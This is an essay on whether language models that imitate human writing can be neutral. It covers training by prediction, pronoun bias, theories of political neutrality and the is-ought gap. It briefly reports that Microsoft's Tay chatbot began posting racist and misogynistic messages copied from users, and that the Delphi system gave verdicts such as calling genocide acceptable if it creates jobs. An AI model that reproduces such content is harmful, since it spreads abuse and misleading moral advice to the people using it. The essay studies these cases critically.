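# Can a model that copies human behaviour be neutral? Imitation, bias and the choice of a default

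## What a model copies, and why copying looks neutral

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. The large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini learn these probabilities by predicting the next word in enormous collections of writing, most of it by people. The result resembles a copy of how people write. Some engineers and commentators conclude that such a model takes no position of its own. In their view, if it calls doctors "he" more often than "she", it does so because people do, and any complaint should be directed at those people. Critics answer that a copy of slanted writing is itself slanted, and that somebody had to decide what to copy.

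Imitation here means training a model to produce what the people in its data would produce in the same situation. Whether imitation can be neutral depends partly on how the training works.

### Training by prediction

CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, says that a language model receives a prompt, calculates what is likely to come next and produces an output. It learns to do this during pre-training. The model is given a stretch of text with the next word hidden and assigns a probability to every word that could follow. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the word the writer used would have received a higher probability. This repeats across a vast body of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources for the company's training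 information: the public internet, material from partner organisations, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide.

Pre-training adjusts the model to reduce its average loss over the whole text, which is called the cross-entropy. The loss for each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. It is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is one half, and about 4.6 when it is one in a hundred.

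*Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) gives the standard reason for scoring language models by cross-entropy. It defines a language as a probability distribution over sequences of words, and a language model as a second distribution built to approximate the first. A good model approximates it closely. Nobody can observe the true distribution of human language, so developers use a very large sample of text in its place and use cross-entropy to measure how well the model fits that sample.

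The mathematics shows what a low score requires. Call the distribution of the human text *p* and the model's distribution *q*. As *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) sets out, the cross-entropy splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

The first part, H(p), measures how unpredictable the human text is, and training cannot reduce it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from that of the text, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Reducing the loss therefore moves the model towards its data, and *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) concludes that the model's probabilities come to reflect the frequencies in the training text.

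### Seven hundred doctors

An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose that a body of text contains 1,000 sentences that state a doctor's sex, that 700 of them say "he" and 300 say "she", and that nothing else in the sentences helps to predict which. The model must settle on one probability, *q*, for "he", which leaves 1 − *q* for "she". Its average loss on these sentences is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

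The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which equals zero when *q* is 0.7. The loss there is about 0.611, which is H(p) in the example. It can't go lower, because even a model that matches the data exactly can't predict with certainty which pronoun the next sentence will have. A model that splits its probability evenly has a loss of about 0.693. Training penalises the even split because the data are uneven, and it adjusts the parameters until the extra loss of 0.082 is gone.

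Exaggerating the majority usage also raises the loss. A model that gives "he" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.765, worse than the even split, and a model that gives "she" zero probability has an infinite loss, because 300 sentences contain that word. To minimise its loss, the model has to keep the minority usage at its own rate. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that a model can reach a low loss only by covering as much of the reference distribution as possible.

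Real models lean in the same direction as the invented one. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) recorded the pronouns that 22 models, most of them now superseded, generated for different occupations. For stereotypically male occupations, GPT-4 produced "he" 48% of the time, and most of the models rarely used "she" or "they". For stereotypically female occupations, GPT-3.5 Turbo, LLaMA 2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each used "she" in over 45% of completions and "he" in under 4%. Exact copying would also require the lean to be the same size as the one in the training text, which these figures do not establish.

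### How faithful the copy is

Researchers have studied fidelity through calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare it to weather forecasting. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Calibration is a weaker property than copying. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with no knowledge of the language can pass a minimal calibration test by assigning equal probability to every possible text.

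There is a good theoretical reason to expect models to be calibrated after pre-training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) consider a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from its most probable answers would lower its loss, and the shift is simple to learn, so training should already have produced it. They tested this prediction on models from several families, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. They drew many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared the share of the most common answer with how often that answer was correct. For models fresh from pre-training, the two matched well when the models answered in a word or a sentence, but not reliably when they reasoned step by step first. The test compares models with correct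 answers, not with what people typically write, so it supports the copying picture only indirectly.

But Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) report in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* that when a task calls for outputs that follow an intended distribution, models' probabilities often fit it poorly. Extra training on mathematical distributions improved the fit in all four model families they tested, though it sometimes made arithmetic worse. So a model may have learned a 70/30 split from its training text and still fail to produce one on request.

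The model also copies something more abstract than a stock of sentences. Resnik stresses that these systems get their power from generalisation. *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae seldom appear in the same passage, but both appear near the word "outnumbered", and a model can connect them through it. Chains of such links let a model take a sentence that nobody has written before and continue it as people who write such sentences probably would.

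### From base model to assistant

A base model is a model that has only been through pre-training. It continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer, or with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

The assistants that the public uses have gone through a further stage, post-training, in which developers train the base model on demonstrations, ratings or written principles. OpenAI says the purpose is to "incorporate human choice into the model". Resnik describes the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The base model generates sample responses, and people label them good or bad, or rank them, following the developer's instructions. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its responses score well. The developer also adds a penalty for moving too far from the base model,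 because otherwise the output can degenerate into gibberish that scores well. An assistant is therefore a base model that developers have corrected, and the correction has measurable effects. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

If a model gives "he" a probability of 0.7 and "she" 0.3, a program still needs a rule, called the decoding method, for choosing one of them. Choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities preserves the split over many outputs, but other common rules do not.

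The case for neutrality is strongest for a base model that picks each token in proportion to its predicted probability, because its text then comes closest to a plain sample of what people would write.

### Two senses of bias

Whether the model with *q* = 0.7 is biased depends on the standard. It matches its data exactly, so an even split would be the biased estimate. Measured against parity between the sexes, it leans towards men by 20 percentage points. Neither description implies wrongdoing. But in everyday speech, calling a hiring panel biased is an accusation, and arguments about language models often switch between these two uses of the word.

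Resnik distinguishes bias from harmful bias. His definition of bias has no moral content. A system is biased to the extent that its outputs follow from its prior dispositions and ignore the case in front of it. Some bias is necessary, since nothing can learn from examples without prior dispositions about how to generalise from them. Harmful bias is narrower, and Resnik ties it to using information that is unacceptable for the purpose at hand. He gives the example that American nurses are likely to wear blue at work and likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. Both are statistical facts that could have been otherwise. Guessing from blue clothing that someone is a nurse harms nobody, but assuming at a party that the woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than the man in a suit would be offensive, even if the odds supported it. Both facts appear in the training text as patterns of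 words, and prediction gives a model no way to tell which one is acceptable to use.

The same skewed pattern can be harmless in one use and unfair in another. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) compares two cases in which people were sorted alphabetically by surname. At an exam Stinson supervised, the last group was almost entirely Asian, but it had the same desks and lighting as every other group, so the sorting did no harm. When Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically in 2020, they ran short of teachers before reaching the end of the list. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, lost two weeks of schooling.

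People apply both standards, sometimes within a few minutes of each other. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) revisit experiments from 2019 in which participants were given a man and a woman and estimated the chance that the man was the doctor or the pilot. The participants used the sex ratios of the professions competently. They then read about a "Person X", who judged that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had done so. They rated X's statement as unfair and unintelligent, and their written comments on the doctor case often used the word "sexist". Vitali and Banaji gave the same tasks to two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models' median starting estimates that the man was the doctor were about 0.73 and 0.67, close to the invented 0.7, and their verdicts on X were harsher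 than the participants'.

Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, which fits the human participants to some extent but fits the models less well. In nearly every trial of the doctor task, the models estimated that no nurses perform surgery. On that assumption, anyone who has performed surgery must be the doctor, whether man or woman, and X has made a mistake. A person can also believe, without contradiction, that an estimate is accurate and that voicing it about a particular woman is unfair.

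### The argument from copying

With these distinctions in place, the claim that a copying model is neutral can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. The model reproduces what people write, without choosing among it.
2. Reproducing what exists, with nothing chosen, favours nobody.
3. Reproducing a view is not holding it or recommending it.

Therefore the model is neutral.

The first premise describes the model. The second is that such a model doesn't favour some people over others, and the third is that it doesn't favour some opinions over others. A defender needs all three, because a model could treat every group alike and still promote particular opinions, or could promote none and still serve one group better than another.

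The best support for the first premise is the loss function, which contains no term for truth, decency or political side. In the doctor example, it penalises the even split and the exaggerated stereotype by the same formula, and if the counts were reversed it would push just as hard towards "she". Any lean in the output therefore seems to come from the text. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, took this view in 2020 after an image tool turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a white man's face. Stinson quotes him as saying "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and reports a cruder popular version, in which algorithms are morally neutral because they are mathematics and mathematics is objective. Someone making the argument from copying does not need the cruder version. They can accept that the output leans and deny only that the model or its maker caused the lean.

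The second premise is appealing because favouring someone seems to require a choice in their favour. Imagine a clerk who counts the thousand sentences and reports 700 and 300. Women in medicine may dislike the figures, but the clerk has not favoured men by reporting them. A clerk who reports 500 and 500 has intervened, and must explain why he chose 500 rather than 450 or 600. Any correction needs a target, while leaving the numbers alone appears not to. People disagree about targets, so whoever picks one has taken a side. The same worry led Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, to defend models that reflect real usage.

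The third premise rests on familiar practices. Court reporters write down perjury, historians quote propaganda and novelists write dialogue for murderers, and nobody takes the words for their own opinions. A base model looks like an extreme case of the same thing. Given the opening of a socialist or a free-market pamphlet, it will continue in support of the same view, so it is hard to say which of the two it could hold. Kalai and colleagues note that large bodies of text contain many factual mistakes and that base models may repeat them. A defender can accept this and reply that a repeated misconception is an accurate record of what people say.

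## What it means to be neutral

The argument from copying is meant to show that a model is neutral, so it matters what neutrality requires. Political philosophers have debated this since the 1970s, mostly in relation to the state. Many liberals hold that a government should be neutral between its citizens' conceptions of the good (their views of what makes a life worth living). The debate has produced more precise definitions than those in everyday speech, and several arguments that neutrality is impossible.

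### Aim, procedure and effect

Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, a book that first appeared in 1993, distinguishes three senses of the word.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, cite John Rawls's formula for neutrality of aim, which forbids the state to act with the intention of helping one comprehensive doctrine over another. A comprehensive doctrine is a person's whole outlook on life and on right and wrong, such as a religion. Neutrality of procedure requires that the rule the state follows can be justified without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to values such as impartiality and consistency, which favour none of the contending sides. Neutrality of effect requires that the state's actions give no doctrine an advantage over its rivals in winning and keeping followers.

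Rawls claims only neutrality of aim for his theory. Its principles of justice are substantive moral claims, so it is not neutral in procedure. He gives up neutrality of effect because he thinks no just society could achieve it. The basic institutions of any just society will influence which doctrines last and which attract followers, and he thinks trying to cancel that influence is futile. Patten gives some examples in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012). Where the law protects basic liberties, a dull or unpopular way of life is less likely to survive than if the law stopped people from leaving it. A fair distribution of resources makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Liberals don't usually think either group is owed compensation.

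A football referee can be neutral in some senses but not in others. Suppose one team relies on rough tackling and the other on passing. The referee does not try to help either side, and he awards a free kick for the same foul whichever team commits it. He is neutral in aim and in procedure, but not in effect, because his decisions will still hurt the rough team more.

Neutrality of aim is a weak test on its own. Patten imagines legislators who have no opinion on whether the majority's religion is true but make it the official religion because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority. They do not aim to promote the religion for its own sake, yet an established church is a standard example of a state taking sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) describes how defenders of neutrality can repair the test by forbidding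 the state to favour one conception of the good even as a means to a neutral end such as civil peace.

Patten looks at the policy itself. On his account, neutrality of treatment, a state is neutral when its policies accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally. He compares it with a philanthropist supporting two worthy projects. She could equalise inputs by giving each the same amount of money, or equalise outcomes by giving whatever amounts would bring them closest to equal success. In another of his examples, a local authority opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Softball players and cricketers have the same right to use it, but if only a handful of people want cricket, they will never have enough players for a proper game. The policy still treats the two groups equally, even though it helps the softball players more. Neutrality of treatment is close to neutrality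 of procedure, but Patten's test concerns the terms that a policy offers each side, while Rawls's concerns the reasons for the rule.

The other classic account is Joseph Raz's, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) quotes its definitions at length. What Raz calls principled neutrality requires that a person can affect how the parties fare, helps or hinders them to the same degree, and acts as he does because the effect is equal. Someone who affects the parties equally for unrelated reasons has only by-product neutrality. Both kinds require an equal effect, so Raz's standard is stricter than the one Rawls adopts.

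### Ideas that neutrality is easily confused with

If a newspaper reports every scandal in one party and none in its rival, its choice of stories favours the rival even if every story is accurate, meaning that its statements match the facts. Objectivity means judging by evidence and standards that other people can check. A court-appointed engineer who examines a collapsed balcony may objectively conclude that the builder was to blame, and her finding then supports the owner against him.

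Neutrality differs from balance, which means giving equal space or time. A broadcaster that gives the two largest parties half an hour each is balanced between those two, but if five parties are standing, it leaves out three. Neutrality also does not require indifference, which is a lack of interest in who wins. A mediator may privately hope that a divorcing husband keeps the house and still give both spouses the same hearing. Silence is not always neutral either, since a witness who saw which driver ran the red light and says nothing helps that driver.

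Much of the evidence for a copying model concerns its accuracy, which alone does not show whether the model is neutral between men and women.

### The midpoint

Iwasa and Fisher and colleagues both argue that strict neutrality is out of reach, and one of their arguments concerns the middle ground. It has three premises:

1. To be neutral between opposed positions, one must occupy a point that favours none of them.
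2. Every such point is itself a position, which some people hold and others reject.
3. To occupy a position is to favour the people who hold it.

Fisher and colleagues argue that moderate views, which lie between the left and the right, are also a political position.

Iwasa illustrates the argument with two people who want different amounts of some good, −4 and 6. The state can supply 1, which is 5 away from what each of them wants. If a third person wants exactly 1, the distances become 5, 5 and 0, and no other amount is equally far from all three. With many people, the chance that a neutral amount exists is close to zero. Iwasa adds that the state could come nearer to neutrality by supplying an absurd amount, such as 1,000. The distances would then be 1,004, 994 and 999, which are almost equal as proportions. In absolute terms, though, the gap between the best-served and the worst-served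 person would grow from 5 to 10. Whether the state has become more neutral therefore depends on how one compares the distances.

The first premise is the doubtful one. An official who counts votes for parties that want −4, 1 and 6 takes no position on the scale. The winning amount will suit some voters better than others, but the official does not favour those voters by counting the votes.

The argument also treats neutrality as something a person has towards everyone at once. Ordinarily, it is a relation between particular parties on a particular question. A country can be neutral between two armies while it is at war with a third. Sher (2009) makes a related demand in *The principle of neutrality*: before we can evaluate a principle of neutrality, we must know which agents it binds, at which political levels it applies and which ways of promoting the good it forbids. In Iwasa's example,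 supplying 1 is neutral between the first two people whatever the third wants. It stops being neutral only when the question is how to treat all three.

Raz doubted that political questions stay so narrow. When a state tries to be neutral between whole ways of life, nearly everything it does affects the competition between them. Wojciech Sadurski, a legal philosopher whose criticisms Iwasa discusses, replied that people can usually separate the issues. People arguing about obscene books may disagree about which policy would be neutral, but they can agree on what the dispute is about. Sadurski seems right about disputes of that size, but separating the issues does not guarantee that each one has a neutral solution. Iwasa points out that when a state lets a believer become a priest, it favours religious freedom over the wishes of people who want a wholly atheist community.

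These replies do not refute the midpoint argument's claim that a view can be moderate without being neutral. A model that answers every question about taxation with the centrist view sides with centrists against everyone else.

### Doing nothing

Even staying out of a dispute can favour one side. The philosopher Alan Montefiore described a father whose two children each ask for his support in a quarrel. The older and stronger child will win if the father refuses to intervene, and will also win if he helps both equally. Montefiore remarks that this may look like a very odd form of neutrality to the weaker child.

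People use such cases to argue that inaction is not neutral. They reason that a neutral party must not favour anyone, that standing aside from an unequal contest lets the stronger side win, and that letting a side win when one could have prevented it amounts to favouring that side. Fisher and colleagues accept this conclusion and note that writers have applied it to racism in the United States and to wars between states of unequal strength.

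Raz, by contrast, thought that the father who stays out of the two children's quarrel is neutral but unfair, and that in some circumstances there is no reason to be neutral. On this view, the weaker child has a good complaint about fairness, not neutrality. This weakens the last premise, because letting something happen need not mean favouring the person who gains from it.

Whether failing to help is the same as hindering depends on a baseline, the state of affairs from which a departure counts as an intervention. Raz's example, which Iwasa quotes, is Uruguay during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay had no dealings with either country. Suppose it could have supplied something useful to both armies, and only one of them was short of it. If failing to help that side counts as hindering it, Uruguay must start sending supplies to be neutral. On the ordinary understanding, sending them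 after the war had begun would have broken its neutrality. Doing nothing is neutral if the baseline is the absence of trade, but it hinders the side with the shortage if the baseline is the help Uruguay could have given. Raz claimed that such conflicting baselines are always available and that there is no rational ground for preferring one of them.

Sadurski answered that the warring countries had rational expectations about who would supply them, and that these expectations set the baseline. Neither country expected anything from Uruguay, so it didn't hinder either of them by sending nothing. Iwasa objects that rational people can form different expectations in the same circumstances, depending on their assumptions. Sadurski's answer works for trade between states, because their trading relations give each side a fairly clear idea of what to expect. It helps much less with a new kind of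 institution, when nobody has yet had time to form settled expectations about it.

The inaction argument is therefore stronger against neutrality of effect than against neutrality of procedure. If the father would also have stayed out of the quarrel had the younger child been stronger, his rule does not favour the older child as such. It may still be a bad rule, and a parent who sees a child being bullied should probably drop it.

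People who agree on a baseline can also speak of degrees of neutrality. Fisher and colleagues quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they use it to support a proposal for approximating neutrality in AI systems. Iwasa reads the same book by Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality, though its heading, "The Impossibility of Strict Political Neutrality", leaves room for looser kinds. The two readings conflict less than they seem to. If the baseline is no aid at all, a country that sends ten lorries to one army and nine to the other has departed less from neutrality than a country that sends ten to one and none to the other. But people who disagree about the baseline may also disagree about which of two policies is closer to neutral, and then it is unclear what a state or an AI system should be trying to approximate.

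### Neutrality about neutrality

The remaining argument is against the ideal of neutrality itself. Anyone who asks a state to be neutral has to justify it, usually by appealing to values such as tolerance, civility and personal autonomy. Some people reject those values, so anyone who demands neutrality on these grounds is taking sides against them. Michael Perry, whom Iwasa quotes, concludes that "there is no neutral justification for neutral political justification." A theocrat and a Stalinist, for example, each have a different conception of politics, and a case for neutral politics is a case against both.

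The premises are hard to deny, and Rawls more or less accepts them. He thinks reasonable doctrines endorse some form of the argument for toleration, and he expects fundamentalists and dictators to reject it. He calls their doctrines politically unreasonable and adds that, within political liberalism, "nothing more need be said". The neutrality he defends is between doctrines that accept a constitutional democracy.

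Neutrality can rest on non-neutral reasons without defeating itself. Patten points out that people often have such reasons for being neutral. The United States might stay out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep the friendship of Sweden, which is also staying out. Its reason is partial to Sweden, but it is still neutral between Denmark and Norway. Patten calls this kind of neutrality a downstream value because it follows from other values that aren't presented as neutral. Charles Larmore also separates neutrality from the reasons for it in his reading of John Stuart Mill, which *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* summarises. On that reading, Mill's principles are neutral between conceptions of the good life, but his justification for them is not, because it rests on the disputed value of individuality. Larmore considers this a weakness in Mill's case, since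 people who don't share the value can reasonably object. This weakness in the justification would not make the principles themselves favour one way of life.

A referee can be neutral between the teams, but he can't be neutral about the rules and still referee. A football player penalised for picking up the ball and running with it can rightly complain that the referee has favoured football over rugby, but not that he has favoured the other team. Someone who thinks the rules are bad may therefore have a real grievance against a referee who applies them perfectly neutrally.

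Patten goes further and says that people who want to deny others their freedom contradict themselves if they demand neutral treatment. They would be claiming a fair opportunity to live by their own values while asking the state to refuse it to others. This argument works only against people who appeal to that opportunity. A theocrat who says that his religion should rule because it is true is consistent, since he is asking for victory rather than fair treatment, and a defender of neutrality has to oppose him on the merits.

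Some philosophers who want the state to promote good lives could still accept a limited form of neutrality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a restricted principle under which the state is neutral only between ideals that have followers in the society and that reason cannot rank against one another.

### The three senses and the copying model

The test of aim is the easiest one for a model that copies a body of text to pass. Its loss function, cross-entropy, contains no reference to any side, and anyone can inspect the formula, unlike a legislator's mind. Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody can establish that a policy is neutral, partly because a decision-maker's true intentions are hard to discover. The formula removes some of that difficulty, but it doesn't show why a company chose to copy one body of text over another.

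But passing this test proves little. Hail that flattens one farmer's wheat and misses his neighbour's has no aim of favouring the neighbour. If a model has no intentions, it is neutral in aim only in the way hail is. Its developers do have intentions, but these may be as innocent as those of Patten's legislators, who did not set out to promote a religion for its own sake. Raz's definitions are no easier to meet. Principled neutrality requires someone to treat the parties alike because the effect on them is equal, and a developer who trains by prediction because it works well is not acting for that reason. By-product neutrality does not require that reason, but it does require the equal effect.

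That effect is hard to find. Suppose that a thousand people each ask the model from the doctor example for one sentence. About 700 of them will read "he". The model has changed nothing if the baseline is existing text, but compared with an even split it has added 400 more sentences about men than about women. The accuracy of the copy doesn't settle whether existing text is the right baseline. Fisher and colleagues also note that a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular instance, and here each person sees only one pronoun. On political subjects, the effect may extend to users' opinions and decisions. Fisher and colleagues cite studies in which politically biased models influenced both, and a faithful copy of a lopsided debate might do the same.

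Neutrality of procedure is the most promising sense for a defender of copying. The rule gives every usage the share it has in the text, and it applies to "he" and "she" alike. But the rule itself also needs a justification that does not favour a side, because two rules can each treat everything they count equally and still give different shares. Suppose the 700 sentences with "he" came from 50 writers and the 300 with "she" came from another 50. The share for "he" is 70% if each sentence counts once, but 50% if each writer counts once.

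If the task is to predict the next sentence in the collection, counting sentences is the right rule, and one can defend it without mentioning men or women. The defence is weaker if a hospital uses the model to draft its job advertisements. The hospital wants to know how to address the people it hopes will apply, and it can't learn that from how often a pronoun appears in old text. A rule can therefore be neutral in procedure for one task and lack a neutral justification for another.

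The second premise of the argument from copying is that reproducing what exists, with nothing chosen, favours nobody. If this means that nobody intended to favour anyone, the premise may well be true, but critics of these models can accept it and keep their complaint. If it means that the effects favour nobody, the premise is false on at least some reasonable baselines, and few policies of any kind would pass that test. The argument therefore depends on neutrality of procedure, which is more than Rawls claimed for his own theory. This requires a reason, acceptable to the sides concerned, for treating the frequencies in a body of text as the right ones to reproduce in a given use. Anyone who gives such a reason is defending a choice of rule, which contradicts the premise that nothing was chosen.

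## From what people do to what a model should do

A defender of copying needs a reason to think the frequencies in a body of text are the right ones to reproduce. The frequencies can't supply that reason, because they record only what people have written. David Hume noticed the underlying problem in the eighteenth century: writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) make the same objection to machines that get their values by imitation, in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*.

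### An "ought" from an "is"

Descriptive statements report how things are, and normative statements guide action or pass judgement. "Lying is unethical" is normative. "Many people find deception to be unethical" is descriptive even though it mentions ethics, because it reports an opinion that a survey could confirm. Kim and colleagues give this example of a bad argument:

Premise: "Few people tell the truth."
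Conclusion: "Therefore, not telling the truth is ethical."

They call the mistake the naturalistic fallacy, a term the philosopher G. E. Moore coined in 1903. They object that the premise doesn't support the conclusion, even if the conclusion is true. For example, we can't tell whether deception is right or wrong from how many people practise it.

Their principle covers any conclusion *c* and the full set of premises *p* that someone offers for it. If *c* is normative and *p* alone grounds it, then *p* contains at least one normative statement:

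N(c) ∧ G(c) → N(p)

Here N means "is normative" and G(c) means that the premises fully ground the conclusion. So if none of the premises is normative, they can't fully ground a normative conclusion.

The condition about grounding covers cases where a valid inference introduces a moral word without support. From "Few people tell the truth", one can validly infer "Not all people are truth-tellers, or deception is ethical", because the first half is enough to make the whole sentence true. But the premise doesn't support the claim that deception is ethical, and nobody could use the sentence to defend a lie. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers disagree about how robust the fallacy is, and they rely on this modest version.

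"70% of the sentences in the invented text about doctors use 'he'" is a descriptive claim, while "a model should use 'he' 70% of the time" is a normative one. The difference is easy to miss because training on the text makes the model reproduce the 70% rate without anyone having to give a reason for it.

### Imitated and anchored values

Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways of giving a machine values. The mimetic way copies human activity that bears on values, including behaviour, survey answers and what people say about right and wrong. The anchored way ties the machine's conduct to intrinsic values, such as health and fairness, which matter for their own sake. Money is not an intrinsic value, because people want it for what it buys. An anchored machine could be programmed always to be honest, with the usual exceptions, such as lying to an armed madman who asks where your spouse is. A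 mimetic machine could be made as honest as the average person. If the average person lied in one conversation out of ten, the mimetic machine would be working properly when it did the same.

Kim and colleagues' main example of imitation is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from the people who wrote to it. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and it began to post similar ones. Kim and colleagues call the case a prime example of the harm done by the naturalistic fallacy. But Tay drew no conclusions about ethics, so it did not commit the fallacy itself. A person would commit it by concluding that Tay's tweets must be acceptable because they resembled other people's. Microsoft evidently did not think so, since it shut Tay down even though the bot was copying its users successfully.

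Imitation worked better for a robot wheelchair that Johnson and Kuipers built in 2018. Its software learned from watching pedestrians, who kept to the right, and it steered to the right as well. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) point out that the same method could have produced a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street, where people jostle. They conclude that ethics entered this project through the choice of training set. The researchers had to judge that these pedestrians were worth copying.

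### Premises that would close the gap

A defender of imitation can make the inference valid by adding a bridge premise, which links a fact about what people do to a conclusion about what ought to be done:

1. Most people do X in this situation.
2. Machines ought to do what most people do.
3. Therefore a machine in this situation ought to do X.

The conclusion now follows, and the question is whether the second premise is true.

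Kim and colleagues consider a more attractive version, "machines ought to have our values". They object first that most people cheat a little, but often enough to matter, so machines that copied them would do harm. They also argue that the premise is self-defeating. People don't want the values they observe in others even for themselves, because they know they will observe bad conduct along with good. A machine that had our values would share that reluctance, and so would have a reason not to copy what it observed.

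The second objection applies to only one meaning of "our values". The phrase can mean the values that people's conduct reveals or the values they would stand by on reflection. If it means the first, the premise is self-defeating when people reject what they observe. If it means the second, the premise is plausible but no longer supports copying conduct, and somebody has to find out which values people would stand by.

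In their 2019 paper, Kim and colleagues reject the claim "Machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values" as "unacceptable on its face". For example, whole societies have practised and condoned slavery. A developer can keep such conduct out of the training data, but the machine's norms then rest on the developer's principles, which the developer has to state and defend.

"What is common is permissible" is a weaker principle, since it only allows a machine to do what people do, but slavery is a counterexample to it too. Counting votes instead of actions doesn't help much either. The Moral Machine, a website from the MIT Media Lab, has collected more than 30 million responses to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. One group of researchers aggregated such responses using the Borda count, a voting method that turns rankings into points. Kim and colleagues reconstruct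 the reasoning with the bridge premise that the option with the most points is the right one. Their counterexample is the Pennsylvania constitutional convention of the 1830s, which voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote.

Custom does sometimes affect what is right. In some places, drivers joining a main road must wait for a gap in the traffic. In others, they push in, and the other drivers expect this and make room. Kim and colleagues think that pushing in can be acceptable where drivers expect it, because it satisfies a principle of generalisation. Under this principle, an agent must be able to believe rationally that the reasons for an action would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted on them. A shoplifter who takes a watch because he wants it and can get away with it fails this test. If everyone in his position stole, the shop would install better security, and he could not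 get away with it. The driver who pushes in passes, because everyone there already drives that way and the traffic still flows.

In this example, the custom is a fact to which a moral principle applies, and the same principle would forbid the manoeuvre in a city where nobody makes room. A machine that watches drivers learns the custom, which it needs to know, but it also needs the principle. Similarly, any general argument for giving existing practice the benefit of the doubt would have to explain why the practice deserves it.

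For some features of text, it is easy to find a premise that links what people do to what a model should do. A model should spell "colour" as its British readers do, because the purpose of spelling is to make words recognisable. It is harder to defend on these grounds calling a doctor "he" by default. Readers who expect "he" may be surprised by "she", but they don't rely on the pronoun the way drivers rely on one another to keep to the same side of the road.

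### Does a predictor draw an "ought" at all?

The main objection to this criticism is that predicting something is different from recommending it. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain isn't recommending rain, and a model that gives "he" a probability of 0.7 isn't recommending that doctors be male. There is no fallacy without a normative conclusion, and a probability isn't normative. Kim and colleagues accept this for pure research. They find no fallacy in a separate study that used the Moral Machine data to describe how people decide, although they suggest that "Opinions about a Machine" would be a more accurate title for the website.

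The objection is right about the prediction but leaves out how people use it. If a hospital lets the model write its job advertisements, it prints words because people would probably write them. Whoever set this up has treated what people would probably write as what the hospital should write, which is a normative conclusion even if nobody has stated it.

Researchers argued about this at length over Delphi, a system that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe training a language model on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, made by crowdworkers, people paid small sums for online tasks. A user typed in an action and received a verdict. The verdict was "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" again for killing one to please a child. Delphi's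 accuracy, measured as agreement with the crowdworkers, was 92.8% on examples held back from training, against 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading model of the period.

Jiang and colleagues called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe about right and wrong. They based it on a procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951, which looks for shared patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues replied that a system that outputs moral judgements is normative whatever its makers intend, because a moral judgement is a claim about how things ought to be.

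In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues answered with the example of the World Values Survey, which has collected people's moral views in many countries since 1981. The survey reports the dominant opinion in each place, and nobody assumes its staff endorse those opinions. The researchers said people could read Delphi's outputs the same way.

The comparison between Delphi and a survey is weaker than it looks, because survey results show who was asked and how many disagreed, whereas Delphi's free-form answer was just "it's wrong". Some of its answers probably didn't reflect anyone's opinion. Jiang and colleagues record that Delphi called genocide "okay" if it creates jobs. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that it approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called $15 billion wasteful. The website added a disclaimer within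 days of its release, and then terms that users had to accept. Jiang and colleagues also opposed using Delphi for real decisions. These precautions make sense if people were likely to take its verdicts as advice.

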